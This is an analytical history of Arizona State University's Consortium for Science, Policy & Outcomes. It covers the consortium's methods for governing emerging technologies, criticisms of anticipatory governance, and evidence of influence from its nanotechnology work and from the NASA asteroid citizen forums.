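# The influence and criticisms of CSPO's approach to governing emerging technology

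## CSPO's founding and its approach, 1999 to 2008

The Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes (CSPO) is a research and policy unit of Arizona State University. Its staff study how public spending on science and technology leads to social benefits, or fails to, and develop methods for steering new technologies early, with public participation. CSPO opened in 1999 at Columbia University in New York as the Center for Science, Policy & Outcomes. Its founders were Michael Crow, now president of Arizona State, and Daniel Sarewitz, who had worked on Capitol Hill in the 1990s. It became a "Consortium" when it moved to Arizona in 2004, according to its 25th anniversary programme (CSPO, 2024).

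Arthur Daemmrich, who had worked at Harvard Business School and the Smithsonian Institution, became director in February 2023, according to ASU News' *Arthur Daemmrich named director of Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes* (2023). On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Consortium for Science, Policy, and Outcomes*, gives a staff of 14 in 2023, 8 in 2024 and 12 in 2025, when US organisations in the directory averaged 47. In August 2026 CSPO listed ten faculty and staff, including Sarewitz, by then emeritus.

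Three other bodies at the university have worked on similar questions. The Center for Nanotechnology in Society (CNS-ASU) ran on a grant from the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, and the political scientist David Guston directed it from 2005 to 2016. Guston was also the founding director of the School for the Future of Innovation in Society, from 2015 to 2021. His curriculum vitae lists him as co-director of CSPO from 2008 to 2020 as well, which makes the three easy to confuse. The law school has its own centre for law, science and technology, whose scholars work on "soft law", meaning codes of conduct, standards and other rules without legal force. On Think Tanks lists that centre as a separate unit that collaborates with CSPO.

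### Outcomes instead of inputs

Sarewitz traces CSPO to a congressional hearing where Crow testified that science's problem was less the amount of money than how the country organised the institutions that spent it. In ASU News' *Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes celebrates 25 years*, Sarewitz recalled that American science policy at the time "was entirely input driven". Officials tracked how much money went into research institutions but had no tools for working out what it could achieve.

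CSPO's *Vision and Mission* states this argument most fully. According to the document, federal policy since the Second World War has assumed that more science automatically produces better social results. Agencies justify their research budgets with goals such as eliminating health disparities or securing an affordable food supply. In CSPO's view, science has effective ways to judge the quality of research, but few to check whether the research helps achieve those goals.

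One of CSPO's examples is the forecasting of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, up to a year ahead. In Peru, industrial fishing companies used the forecasts to follow the fish, made money and depleted the stocks, while local fishing communities could not use the same information. Another example is AIDS. Research agencies defined it as a biomedical problem, and the resulting drugs were too expensive for most of the world's patients. CSPO picked these cases to make its point and gave no measurements. Cheaper generic drugs and large aid programmes later brought treatment to most people with HIV, which supports what CSPO wrote about patents and distribution more than its view that the research agenda should have been different.

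To connect research with results, CSPO used a method called public value mapping, developed largely by the public administration scholar Barry Bozeman. An analyst starts with the social goals promised in a research programme's statutes and strategy papers, traces the steps through firms, clinics or agencies by which the research would have to achieve them, and looks for the step that fails. A programme can do well on publications and even on sales but still fail, for instance because the people Congress funded it to help cannot afford the product.

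### The Collingridge dilemma and real-time technology assessment

Mapping of this kind needs a programme with some history, which a technology still in the laboratory doesn't have. By the time it does, changing it may be very difficult. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) explains that nobody can predict a technology's outcomes until people adopt it, but once they do, markets, institutions and cultural habits form around it and hold it in place.

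*Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) set out CSPO's answer. Sarewitz was then CSPO's managing director at Columbia, and Guston, who taught at Rutgers University, was a faculty associate. They argued that good decisions do not require accurate predictions, and that societies routinely manage without them. Forecasters cannot predict individual hurricanes far in advance, but building codes, land-use planning and emergency plans still reduce the damage. For technology, the equivalent is to take small steps, watch closely what happens and adjust, which requires somebody to be observing from inside the research.

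Older technology assessment did not offer this. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1974 to 1995, whose experts advised legislators on how to respond to technologies that were already on their way. Guston and Sarewitz wanted social scientists to work alongside the natural scientists from the outset. They took much from constructive technology assessment, a Dutch approach that feeds social concerns back into design, and described the novelty of their own scheme as the assembly of tested parts. It has four components, which they illustrated with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the atomic scale:

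- Analogical case studies look at how people responded to earlier technologies. For artificial cells, a useful precedent would be genetically modified organisms, where the public reacted differently to medical and agricultural uses.
- Research programme mapping uses publication databases and interviews to establish which laboratories are working on what, and where the gaps are.
- Communication and early warning follows media coverage and public attitudes through surveys. One proposed product was a cloud of tiny porous crystals, artificial zeolites, that would float in polluted air and trap the pollutants. Surveys could show early on whether people would accept breathing them in.
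- Technology assessment and choice brings researchers and lay people together to discuss scenarios, and then tracks what they do afterwards.

Guston and Sarewitz described how the last component would ideally work. Social scientists write a first scenario, S, for the effects of a laboratory's work. Researchers and lay people discuss it and develop alternatives, S′ and S″. The researchers take these back to their colleagues and perhaps choose different questions or applications, while everyone records their activities in interviews, surveys or diaries. If S′ or S″ emerges instead of S, the project documents that as an outcome. The project tests the hypothesis that deliberation leads scientists to change their research priorities to increase good effects and reduce bad ones.

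This is an incomplete test because S′ might have emerged without the discussions, and the design has no comparison laboratory that went without them. Real-time assessment also addresses only half of the Collingridge dilemma. It may produce knowledge earlier, but it gives nobody new authority to act on it, so it depends on scientists and funders who are willing to change course.

Guston and Sarewitz acknowledged some practical obstacles. Nanotechnology was already too large and varied for a single assessment, so they proposed pilot projects. They thought lay people might find the subject too abstract before any products existed, and that organisers might have to pay them to take part. For funding, they looked to the Human Genome Project, which had set aside money for research on ethical, legal and social implications. They expected broad acceptance to take decades.

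### Anticipatory governance

Guston and Sarewitz wrote in the 2002 article that technological development is largely unpredictable "and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". Yet by 2008 Guston and colleagues were promoting a programme called anticipatory governance. They still did not believe in prediction, but they had changed what they meant by "anticipatory". Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, derives the word from the Latin for taking something into possession beforehand, relates it to "capacity", and insists that it is not a synonym for "predict" or "foresee".

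The standard early account of anticipatory governance is a handbook chapter by Barben, Fisher and colleagues, *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (2008). A society with anticipatory governance can "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape" the questions that new technologies raise, according to a passage quoted by Selin, one of the chapter's four authors. The more widely used definition comes from Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), which defines it as a capacity, spread through society, to act on many kinds of input and manage new knowledge-based technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston uses governance to mean much more than government, and places licences, liability rules, treaties, standards, codes of conduct, public protest and decisions inside the laboratory between leaving a technology unrestricted and banning it.

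It is fair to credit the chapter's idea to CSPO's people and the projects to CNS-ASU, the nanotechnology centre that held the grant and ran them. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2008 to September 30, 2009* (2009) lists CSPO as the home unit of Daniel Barben, Erik Fisher and Cynthia Selin, and Guston, the fourth author, was CSPO's acting director until June 2008.

Anticipatory governance has three parts: foresight, engagement and integration. CNS-ASU tried all three in a study of nanotechnology and the brain, which it called its first "end-to-end" assessment.

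The centre did its foresight work through a project called NanoFutures. Selin describes how a team wrote ten short technical sketches of imaginary products, drawing on scientific papers, popular science and science fiction. One was a chip in the skull that feeds information into the brain while the user rests. The writers deliberately left out all social consequences so that readers would raise their own concerns. Scientists then commented on whether each product was possible and what breakthroughs it would need, and a team at Georgia Tech searched 4,700 publications for related research. This removed the worst technical errors and gave people in later discussions specific products to argue about. Few scientists wanted to take part, so after trying a mass mailing and hand deliveries, the team fell back on personal contacts, which made the checking less independent. Most of the scientists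 who came to the later workshops already knew the centre or had experience in science policy.

Engagement adds the views of people who have no professional stake in the research. In spring 2008 CNS-ASU held the National Citizens' Technology Forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement, with 74 lay participants in six places, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation. They answered a questionnaire beforehand and received a vetted background document. Guston concluded that ordinary citizens can make discerning judgements about an emerging technology, but conceded that concerns about the online sessions and the demands on participants were reasonable. A more basic weakness was that the forum had no formal or direct link to policymakers' decisions, which a later book chapter, *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, notes. Recruiters had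 told participants that the aim was to produce recommendations for policymakers.

Integration is meant to bring such concerns into the laboratory by having social scientists work closely with the researchers. It is the least well documented part of the brain study. Guston reports "enduring partnerships with scientists and engineers" but names no change in their research. A better example is a different CNS-ASU project, a scenario workshop with a laboratory developing a table-top device to scan blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. Guston writes that the researchers there changed the focus of their work. Elsewhere, a team joined a laboratory group's regular meetings five times over a semester, and the ethical concerns raised were mostly about the group's research animals, many of them primates. Scientists who are willing to discuss ethics may still have different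 concerns from social scientists.

Guston argues that the three parts work only in combination. Citizens need plausible futures to discuss, and social scientists in a laboratory need to know what citizens value. Such a programme requires large grants over many years. The three parts also influenced work beyond nanotechnology. In *Responsible research and innovation*, Stilgoe and Guston describe how a later framework for responsible innovation, a movement strongest in Europe, built on them.

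The 2008 forum used participatory technology assessment, a method in which lay people weigh choices about a technology and report their views to decision-makers. They first read balanced material, question experts and argue with one another, whereas an opinion poll records what people think before they have considered a subject. The method came from Europe, above all from Danish consensus conferences, and the Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment for the 21st Century* counted at least 16 American trials by universities and nonprofit groups by 2010. That year CSPO helped found a network for such work, Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST).

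### Reach, uptake and effect

In 2002, Guston and Sarewitz proposed tracking what participants learned, whether research and political agendas shifted, and whether policy decisions changed. A claim that CSPO has been "influential" could refer to any of these very different achievements, so it helps to separate reach, uptake and effect.

Reach means that people read or heard the ideas. Citations, attendance figures and records of meetings are enough to show it. The 2014 article on anticipatory governance had 426 citations in the Scopus database by September 2025, which is considerable reach among scholars. The contacts with officials at the Environmental Protection Agency and the White House science office that Guston cites as evidence of influence are also examples of reach.

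Uptake means that someone outside CSPO adopted one of its ideas or methods. The evidence has to come from the adopter, as a statute, funding rule or agency procedure, and be traceable to CSPO. Resemblance to CSPO's work is weak evidence, because Dutch and Danish organisations were doing similar things earlier.

CSPO's work had an effect if it changed a decision. Showing this requires a specific decision, a record of how the decision-makers used the work, and some reason to think they would otherwise have chosen differently. The diagnostics laboratory may be a small example, though the account comes from the director of the centre that ran the workshop. CSPO's founding argument implies a stricter test, in which a changed decision counts only if it improves somebody's health, income or safety.

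## Nanotechnology, responsible innovation and the dispute over anticipation, 2003 to 2024

### The 2003 law and the two centres

In 2003, a year after Guston and Sarewitz proposed real-time technology assessment, the U.S. Congress passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. Similar to their proposal, the act required the national research programme to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns while the technology was still developing. These concerns included the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity".

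The law required the programme to fund research on these concerns, make its new nanotechnology research centres address them, and combine this work with the technical research "insofar as possible". The programme also had to hold regular public discussions, for instance through citizens' panels. The council in charge had to consider the public's suggestions but could reject them.

It is hard to establish whether CSPO influenced this text. The statute cites no source, and its provisions resemble the 2002 proposal but also the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project and the consensus conferences that Denmark had made well known. The law more clearly benefited CSPO, because it created federal demand for research that CSPO's staff already wanted to do.

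A further provision, in the U.S. Code's *Additional centers*, called for a national centre to study the social, ethical, legal and workforce implications of nanotechnology. In 2005 the National Science Foundation began funding two, CNS-ASU and a centre at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Together they received over $23 million by 2015, according to the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024). The Santa Barbara centre concentrated on public perceptions and on environmental and workplace risks, according to the university's *A Distinguished Record of Accomplishment*. Guston's curriculum vitae lists main awards to CNS-ASU of $6.2 million and $6.5 million, and supplements that bring its total to about $13.5 million.

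CSPO and the Biodesign Institute were the two organisations that guided CNS-ASU at Arizona State, according to the Nanotechnology Project. The institute's laboratories gave the social scientists nanotechnology research to work with. Partner universities included Wisconsin–Madison, Georgia Tech, North Carolina State and Rutgers. Besides its research and the 2008 citizens' forum, the centre ran an annual winter school, public events and workshops. In one of its surveys, scientists were more worried than the public about some risks of nanotechnology.

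### Social scientists in the laboratory

A related project, Socio-Technical Integration Research, developed the "integration" part of anticipatory governance. Erik Fisher led it with Guston as co-investigator, and the National Science Foundation provided $543,000 for 2009 to 2011. Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, explained that governments were pressing laboratories to address the social side of their work in ways that could change the research itself. Fisher and Guston (2011), in *STIR*, reported that the project had ten investigators and held workshops in the United States, Norway and Japan.

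Each investigator spent several weeks in a laboratory and regularly discussed a current decision, such as which material to use, with a researcher. They went through the reason for the decision, the researcher's considerations, the alternatives and what might follow from each. The investigator did not deliver an ethical verdict. The idea was that scientists who have to spell out their alternatives may notice an overlooked one while the experiment is still easy to change.

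This partly solves the problem of authority in real-time assessment, since the person answering the questions can often act on the answers. A conversation in the lab might lead to a safer solvent, but it has little effect on which products a company sells or which fields a government funds, because researchers don't control those decisions.

### What the evaluation measured

In 2013 CNS-ASU's evaluators surveyed all 798 people in its database, including those who had attended only one event. They received 440 replies and interviewed 80 participants. *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering* (Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues, 2019) examined whether a centre of this kind makes scientists more reflective and more responsive to public concerns. Survey respondents reported more influence from the centre's concepts than from its skills and methods,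 according to a companion article, *Research Network Emergence* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2019). Participants reported using the concepts in research, teaching, professional work and public communication.

This is evidence of uptake, but it comes from people who had chosen to take part, and the survey had no comparison group. The evaluation was also not independent, because Guston and Fisher were among Radatz's co-authors, and two of the companion article's four authors, including Fisher, were affiliated with CSPO.

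In the interviews, a science educator said that CNS-ASU's comparisons of scientists' and the public's views had led to new programmes at the educator's institution. Some environmental scientists studying the spread of nanoparticles chose to write about named consumer products that children were likely to eat. This may be a small effect of CNS-ASU on research, but one environmental scientist who described trying to do work that mattered to society began by saying "I don't know if it's CNS".

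Youtie and colleagues also collected 1,760 publications on the social aspects of nanotechnology, dating from 1990 to March 2013. They credited CNS-ASU with just over 10% of the papers and 14% of the citations, but they also counted 292 publications associated with the centre, which is nearly 17% of the total. Its papers were therefore cited more than average on the first count and less than average on the second. The citation figures include self-citations.

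Their map of co-authors is more informative. CNS-ASU's senior members made up 3% of the authors on it but were far more likely than others to link people who had not worked together. They averaged 1,136 on a standard measure of such links, compared with 54 for authors outside the centre. Youtie and colleagues acknowledged that the centre's money and size might explain its wide reach, and that most authors belonged to no connected group.

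European scholars told the interviewers that they did not find the centre's concepts particularly new. They saw real-time technology assessment as an American adaptation of the Dutch approach, constructive technology assessment. But they were interested that an American centre had put such ideas into practice on a large scale.

### CSPO's share in responsible innovation

Guston was writing about "responsible innovation" by 2004, in a chapter that proposed university centres devoted to it. The term spread in Europe mainly through other people. In 2011 René von Schomberg, of the European Commission, defined responsible innovation as a process in which innovators and the rest of society become "mutually responsive" and aim for acceptable, sustainable and desirable products. In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed four dimensions of responsible innovation: anticipation,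 reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, compared these definitions in a 2017 essay on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog.

The four dimensions overlap considerably with CSPO's three capacities. Foresight corresponds to anticipation, and engagement to inclusion. Integration is close to reflexivity, because it gets researchers to examine their own assumptions. Responsiveness, which means changing course based on what people have learned, has no direct counterpart. CSPO's writers expected it to result from the other three, but the 2008 forum, which had no formal link to decision-makers, showed that it might not.

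There is good evidence that this overlap was more than coincidence. Besides the later acknowledgement by Stilgoe and Guston, Guston's curriculum vitae lists a 2013 chapter, "A Framework for Responsible Innovation", that he and Fisher wrote with Owen, Macnaghten, Stilgoe and Michael Gorman. In 2014 Guston and five colleagues, including Owen and Fisher, launched the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*. Guston and Fisher were still writing for it with European scholars in 2024, in the editorial *Responsible innovation scholarship* (Fisher, Smolka and colleagues, 2024).

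The theory has attracted much more attention than the evidence on how it worked in practice. Scholars have cited *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* hundreds of times, while the evaluation by Radatz and colleagues, published five years later, had seven Scopus citations by May 2024.

CSPO's influence on funders is harder to trace. RRI Tools, a European consortium promoting responsible innovation, names six goals: open access, gender equality, ethics, science education, governance and public engagement. Only public engagement is distinctively close to CSPO's programme. The European Commission paid for some of Guston's work, a €139,000 share of a €3.8 million project, but this shows collaboration, not that the Commission took its policy from CSPO. In 2013, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a framework for researchers to "anticipate, reflect, engage and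 act". It follows the work of Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, so CSPO's contribution is indirect.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has gone furthest in adopting the vocabulary of anticipatory governance. Its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* has five elements, and science ministers welcomed it in 2024, according to the OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies*.

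| CSPO's capacities | Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Anticipation | Foresight and technology assessment |
| Engagement | Inclusion | Engaging stakeholders and society |
| Integration | Reflexivity | Embedding values in innovation |
| No direct counterpart | Responsiveness | Agile and adaptive regulation |
| No direct counterpart | No direct counterpart | International cooperation |

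The first two rows match closely and the next two only roughly. The OECD says its framework draws on its own earlier work and legal instruments. Guston spoke about responsible innovation to an OECD working party in December 2015. That is evidence of CSPO's reach, but a talk and a similar vocabulary do not show that the OECD took its framework from CSPO.

### Nordmann's objection

In the new journal's first issue, Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, criticized anticipation at length in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. He agreed that it is always good to be prepared. The dispute was over whether preparing for a new technology requires even tentative knowledge of what the future may bring.

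Nordmann first distinguishes prediction from readiness. In one experiment, physics students tried to drop a ball onto a marked spot while running across a basketball court. Although they knew the law of inertia, many let go directly above the spot, so the ball landed past it. Basketball players can do this kind of thing without the theory.

People also prepare for surprises in the world they know. Firefighters train for a plane hitting a nuclear power station, and learner drivers watch for a child running after a ball. Nordmann calls such events future only in a trivial sense, because versions of them have already happened. Experience, history and adaptable institutions are enough to prepare for them.

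Nordmann argues that by the time a technology that transforms society is part of daily life, its users will have changed with it and will judge it by values that nobody can know today, so judging it on their behalf is paternalistic. Nordmann contrasts rising sea levels, which continue a present trend, with machines that read minds, which would depend on breakthroughs that nobody had made and on unknown social changes. Nordmann therefore calls working out the machines' effects on privacy "an incoherent task".

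Nordmann argues that trying to anticipate the future has drawbacks. He says policymakers overlooked fracking, which was not a new idea, because they were absorbed in future energy technologies. He also argues that calling a scenario a "possible future" makes it seem half inevitable, so people prepare for it instead of asking whether they want it. Finally, he argues that anticipation encourages the illusion that experts can control history. He thinks practitioners of technology assessment fall for this illusion when they treat the Collingridge dilemma as a problem to solve.

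Nordmann still wants people to imagine different worlds, as proposals to accept or reject. He also wants them to study how earlier technologies turned out and to watch the consequences of new ones as they appear. He considers this compatible with real-time assessment.

Guston had defended speculation in a 2013 chapter, which Nordmann quotes, warning that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help to perpetuate present injustices. The article *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* also answered critics who thought the approach shared the hubris of the technologies it studied. It argued that bringing previously excluded people into discussions of the future can help steer technology towards humane ends, but is not a complete solution. Cynthia Selin, who had run the NanoFutures project, defended foresight as a way of making people reflect.

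Later defenders of anticipation distinguished four ways of using the future: predicting it, planning strategically for it, exploring several possibilities, and examining the hopes and assumptions behind visions people already promote. Nordmann's objection is strongest against prediction, which CSPO's writers had rejected since 2002, and he recommends the last of the four under a different name.

Some of the criticism still applies to CSPO's work. The technical checks in NanoFutures removed mistakes, but they also made a chip in the skull look likely to arrive. Nordmann's advice to learn from history is also sound. Wilsdon, in *From foresight to hindsight*, supported it and asked how policymaking would have to change to use it. CSPO did use history in its analogical case studies.

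The claim that anticipating a transformed future is incoherent is too strong, and later events have weakened the mind-reading example. In 2023 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories people were hearing or imagining. In 2024 Colorado extended its privacy law to neural data. Nordmann could answer that legislators were right to wait until the technology existed. But an earlier discussion of mental privacy could have been useful even without an accurate picture of the device. The charge of paternalism also applies to the people who develop a technology, because they too are choosing for later generations.

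### Does anticipation slow innovation?

Nordmann worried that anticipation gives people an illusion of control, while the science writer Ronald Bailey worried that it would give them too much real control. In *The Luddites' Veto*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Bailey argued that responsible innovation would let people block technologies they had never tried.

Bailey sees responsible innovation as an extension of the precautionary principle, which in its strict form makes innovators show that a new activity will not cause serious harm. Innovators would also have to worry about disrupting a society's values and social relations. Bailey objects that people often dislike new things until they use them. In a 1902 postcard poll in New York, 95% of those who replied opposed raising the speed limit for cars from eight to ten miles an hour. In 1965 only 18% of American women and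 14% of men approved of giving the contraceptive pill to women in college, but by 2022 nearly 90% of Americans thought the pill should be legal. Opinion on in vitro fertilisation turned around within about a decade. Bailey argues that these technologies might never have spread if "tribunals" had enforced the values of the time.

The point about experience is sound and applies to CSPO's citizen forums. Background reading can explain what a product does, but people may still misjudge how they would feel about using it. Bailey's history is less convincing. The New Yorkers were voting on a speed limit, and governments have regulated cars ever since without stopping them. The polls also recorded existing opinions, whereas forums let participants hear evidence and change their minds. Most importantly, neither CSPO nor the 2003 law created a tribunal with a veto.

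Bailey mostly criticises European authors, along with Collingridge and Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard, who asked whether responsible innovation and anticipatory governance could have changed the history of the car. Bailey uses no CSPO project as an example and mentions Arizona State only once, favourably, for a study in which older and disabled people enjoyed riding in Waymo's driverless cars. But Bailey also attacks an article from the journal that Guston helped to found, so CSPO's people gave a platform to some of the views Bailey criticises.

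Walter Valdivia and Guston had rejected the comparison in a 2015 paper for the Brookings Institution. Responsible innovation, they wrote, is "not a doctrine of regulation", much less a form of the precautionary principle. They argued that it does not slow innovation, because it gives researchers and businesses more options. That is plausible when a discussion brings up an alternative that nobody had considered. But Valdivia and Guston also wanted society to have a say in which path innovation takes, and choosing one path can mean delaying or abandoning another.

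Thierer took a position between the two in the Technology Liberation Front essay. Thierer supports "permissionless innovation", which allows experiments by default unless there is a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. Companies can follow that rule and still design products with safety and privacy in mind, and Thierer pointed out that many American codes of conduct and industry working groups already encouraged this. Law often lags behind technology, so informal methods may be the only ones that work in time. Thierer accepted anticipation as long as it did not turn into formal regulation. Thierer also complained that advocates of responsible innovation tended to avoid saying whether they wanted such regulation, and that they neglected existing checks such as liability law, insurance and reputation.

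No CSPO or CNS-ASU project is known to have delayed a technology. Neither body could refuse a licence or cancel a grant, and scientists took part voluntarily. The projects took up some of the researchers' time, but the evaluation did not measure how much. Their record is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a funder or regulator made its approval depend on a citizens' panel. In that case, Bailey's concern about judging a product before using it would matter much more, and Thierer's condition would no longer hold.

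## CSPO in Washington: policy debate and citizen forums, 2008 to 2026

### Articles, seminars and "Saving Science"

CSPO has no official role in Washington, so its influence there depends on persuasion. One outlet is *Issues in Science and Technology*, a policy magazine that Arizona State publishes with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Sarewitz edited it for several years. CSPO also holds seminars at the university's Washington building. One in 2025 covered how the National Institutes of Health pays universities' overhead costs, and a series in spring 2026 dealt with biotechnology, according to CSPO. CSPO's *American Science@250* lists its December 2025 response to a White House request for ideas on speeding up American science. Some people with ties to the university also work in government. Zachary Pirtle, an engineer who studied at Arizona State, was at NASA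 when the agency worked with CSPO in 2014.

All this gives CSPO reach, but it is much less clear what officials have taken from its work. Sarewitz's best-known essay illustrates the problem. "Saving Science," published in *The New Atlantis* in 2016, disputed the belief, made famous by Vannevar Bush's 1945 report to the president, that science serves society best when scientists follow their own curiosity. Sarewitz argued that this freedom had produced masses of unreliable findings, and that much of the technology credited to free inquiry, such as computers and satellites, owed more to a Defense Department that needed things to work. His remedy was to bring science into "a direct, open, and intimate relationship" with society.

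One of the essay's examples was the National Breast Cancer Coalition, a patients' group that won Defense Department money for research and a say in how to spend it. The coalition set a deadline of 2020 for learning how to end the disease, and missed it. The missed deadline does not refute Sarewitz, since conventional research had not ended breast cancer either, but it does show that a clear goal and determined patients are not enough when nobody knows how to reach the goal.

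Curiosity-driven research has also produced useful results that no user would have requested. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, for example, came out of research on how bacteria resist viruses. And the Defense Department is an unusual customer, because it knows what it wants, can test whether a weapon works and then buys it. No customer does the same for a goal such as reducing health disparities.

A more political objection is that opening science to society also exposes it to influence from whoever is in power. *Forum Design Workshop Briefing Document* (Hostetler, Weller and colleagues, 2026), written for CSPO, describes how the federal government had recently cut research staff and budgets and used its funding to force changes on universities. Sarewitz wanted outside influence to enter science "carefully and appropriately", but that phrase doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate.

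Since 2020 the government has set up several bodies for research with practical goals, including a technology directorate at the National Science Foundation and a health agency, ARPA-H. They fit the argument of "Saving Science", but ARPA-H took its name and model from a Defense Department agency founded in 1958. CSPO itself is the clearest user of the essay. Hostetler and colleagues quote it as a central lesson of CSPO's work and the basis for the center's current project on the future of American science.

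### How an ECAST forum works

CSPO has come closer to actual decisions through ECAST, the forum network it helped found in 2010. The other founders were the Museum of Science in Boston, the citizen-science group SciStarter, the Loka Institute and the Wilson Center, so the forums are joint work. *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 the network had held 40 deliberations in 18 American cities with about 2,100 participants. All four authors had worked on the method, and two, Sarewitz and Mahmud Farooque, belonged to CSPO.

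A project takes 18 months to three years and has three phases. In the first, problem framing, small groups of lay people discuss their hopes and concerns with very little background material, so that experts do not set the agenda. They then get more information and discuss the issues that experts have raised. At a separate workshop, experts and interest groups comment on the lay people's concerns and advise on questions for the main forum.

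The second phase is the deliberation, a day-long meeting of 80 to 100 people, who are usually paid $100 each. The organisers use census data to recruit a varied group, and limit the number of people who work or campaign in the field. Participants receive a briefing two weeks ahead. On the day they sit at tables of six to eight with a neutral facilitator. In each session they watch a short video, discuss the issue, complete a group exercise and fill in individual worksheets, so the organisers get their reasons as well as their votes.

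In the last phase, called results and integration, researchers analyse the votes, written reasons and notes from observers at the tables. They take early results to a workshop of experts and officials, who suggest what to analyse further. The workshop is meant to prevent the common problem of forums producing long reports that don't address anyone's questions.

ECAST developed this procedure gradually. Its best-known project, for NASA, had neither the opening discussions among lay people nor the workshop on early results.

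### The asteroid forums

In 2013 NASA was planning to bring an asteroid, or a piece of one, into orbit around the moon for astronauts to visit, and was looking for ways to find and deflect asteroids that might hit the Earth. That summer it asked outsiders for ideas, including on public participation. ECAST heard about the request because an intern had written a blog post on NASA's public outreach, and readers at the agency got in touch. The network had three days to respond. Farooque and Jason Kessler, who ran NASA's Asteroid Grand Challenge, recounted the episode in *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

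The agreement with NASA began in April 2014, with Guston as principal investigator. NASA supplied expertise and background material and helped design the sessions. When its managers heard about the plan, they asked ECAST to move the forums from December to November, so the results would be ready before NASA chose between two versions of the mission. Option A was to capture a whole small asteroid in an inflatable bag, and Option B was to pick up a boulder from a larger asteroid.

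ECAST held forums in Phoenix on 8 November, with 98 participants, and in Boston a week later, with 88. Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues (2015), in *Informing NASA’s Asteroid Initiative*, report that the groups broadly matched the demographics of their states. An online forum attracted too few people for the team to analyse. The participants dealt with four subjects:

| Subject | Main choices | Result |
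|---|---|---|
| Finding asteroids | Current system, more ground telescopes, or telescopes in space | 88% chose space |
| Stopping an asteroid | Civil defence, slow towing, ramming it, or a nuclear explosion, in ten scenarios | Nuclear explosion chosen most often overall, with many reservations |
| The moon-orbit mission | Option A or Option B | 76% chose B |
| Going to Mars | Orbit it, land briefly, or settle | 48% chose orbit, 35% settlement, 17% a brief landing |

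Option B won 91% of the vote in Massachusetts but only 62% in Arizona. Kaplan and colleagues later called the preference "nearly unanimous", which does not fit the Arizona vote. With only two forums and no random sample, the results don't show which figure is closer to what Americans in general would choose after the same discussion. Tomblin and colleagues themselves warn against extrapolating to the public.

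The reasons were more useful to NASA than the percentages. Supporters of B thought it gave better control over the choice of asteroid, used proven technology and was more likely to help defend the Earth. NASA managers could use these reasons to answer colleagues who suspected that lay people had misunderstood the options. However, a single researcher sorted the written reasons into themes, so the team could not check whether a second person would have sorted them the same way.

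### What NASA did with the results

ECAST delivered an interim report on the mission choice on 1 December 2014. In March 2015 NASA announced that it would collect a boulder (JPL, *NASA Announces Next Steps on Journey to Mars*, 2015). The full report came out on 30 August 2015, about 17 months after the project began.

The match between the vote and the decision is weak evidence that the forums influenced NASA, since the agency had its own technical reasons for preferring B. Accounts from NASA staff are better evidence. Kessler recalled that the forum data were not among the decision criteria, but that NASA's leaders asked for a summary as additional information. Lindley Johnson, the agency's planetary defence officer, had expected the public to choose B because it was the logical option. He said NASA had been struggling with the choice, and that public support was not the deciding factor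 but was "maybe what pushed it over the threshold".

NASA clearly adopted the method, since it commissioned the forums, helped design them and changed their date to fit its timetable. The evidence that the forums affected the decision is weaker. Johnson's "maybe" is a recollection from about eight years later, in an article that ECAST's coordinator co-wrote for a magazine that Arizona State co-publishes. It is still better evidence than CSPO has for most of its projects, because it comes from a NASA official who could have denied that the forums mattered. The mission produced no social benefit to measure because the government cancelled it in 2017.

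CSPO has also suggested that the forums helped bring about NASA's planetary defence office. Kaplan and colleagues write that a NASA official, Johnson, made this connection at a public event in March 2018. CSPO's *A Participatory Technology Assessment of NASA’s Asteroid Initiative* lists the event under the heading "Influence on the NASA Office of Planetary Defense". But CSPO's write-up of the event, *How the Public Can Inform Science and Technology Policy*, quotes Johnson only on the general value of citizens' views.

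NASA had other reasons to create the office. Its funding for tracking nearby asteroids had already risen from about $20 million in 2012 to $40 million in 2014, according to Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative*. In September 2014, two months before the forums, NASA's inspector general had recommended making the asteroid programme more formal. The participants' enthusiasm may have encouraged officials, but NASA would probably have created the office anyway.

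### Forums without a decision to inform

Two earlier projects, the 2008 National Citizens' Technology Forum and World Wide Views on Global Warming, had no such connection to an agency. The Danish Board of Technology ran World Wide Views in September 2009, before the United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen. About 4,000 people in 38 countries discussed the same questions, and large majorities wanted a strong agreement, but the conference ended without a binding treaty. Arizona State hosted the Phoenix forum, one of five in the United States. CSPO deserves little credit or blame for the overall result, because the Danish board had designed the project and written the questions.

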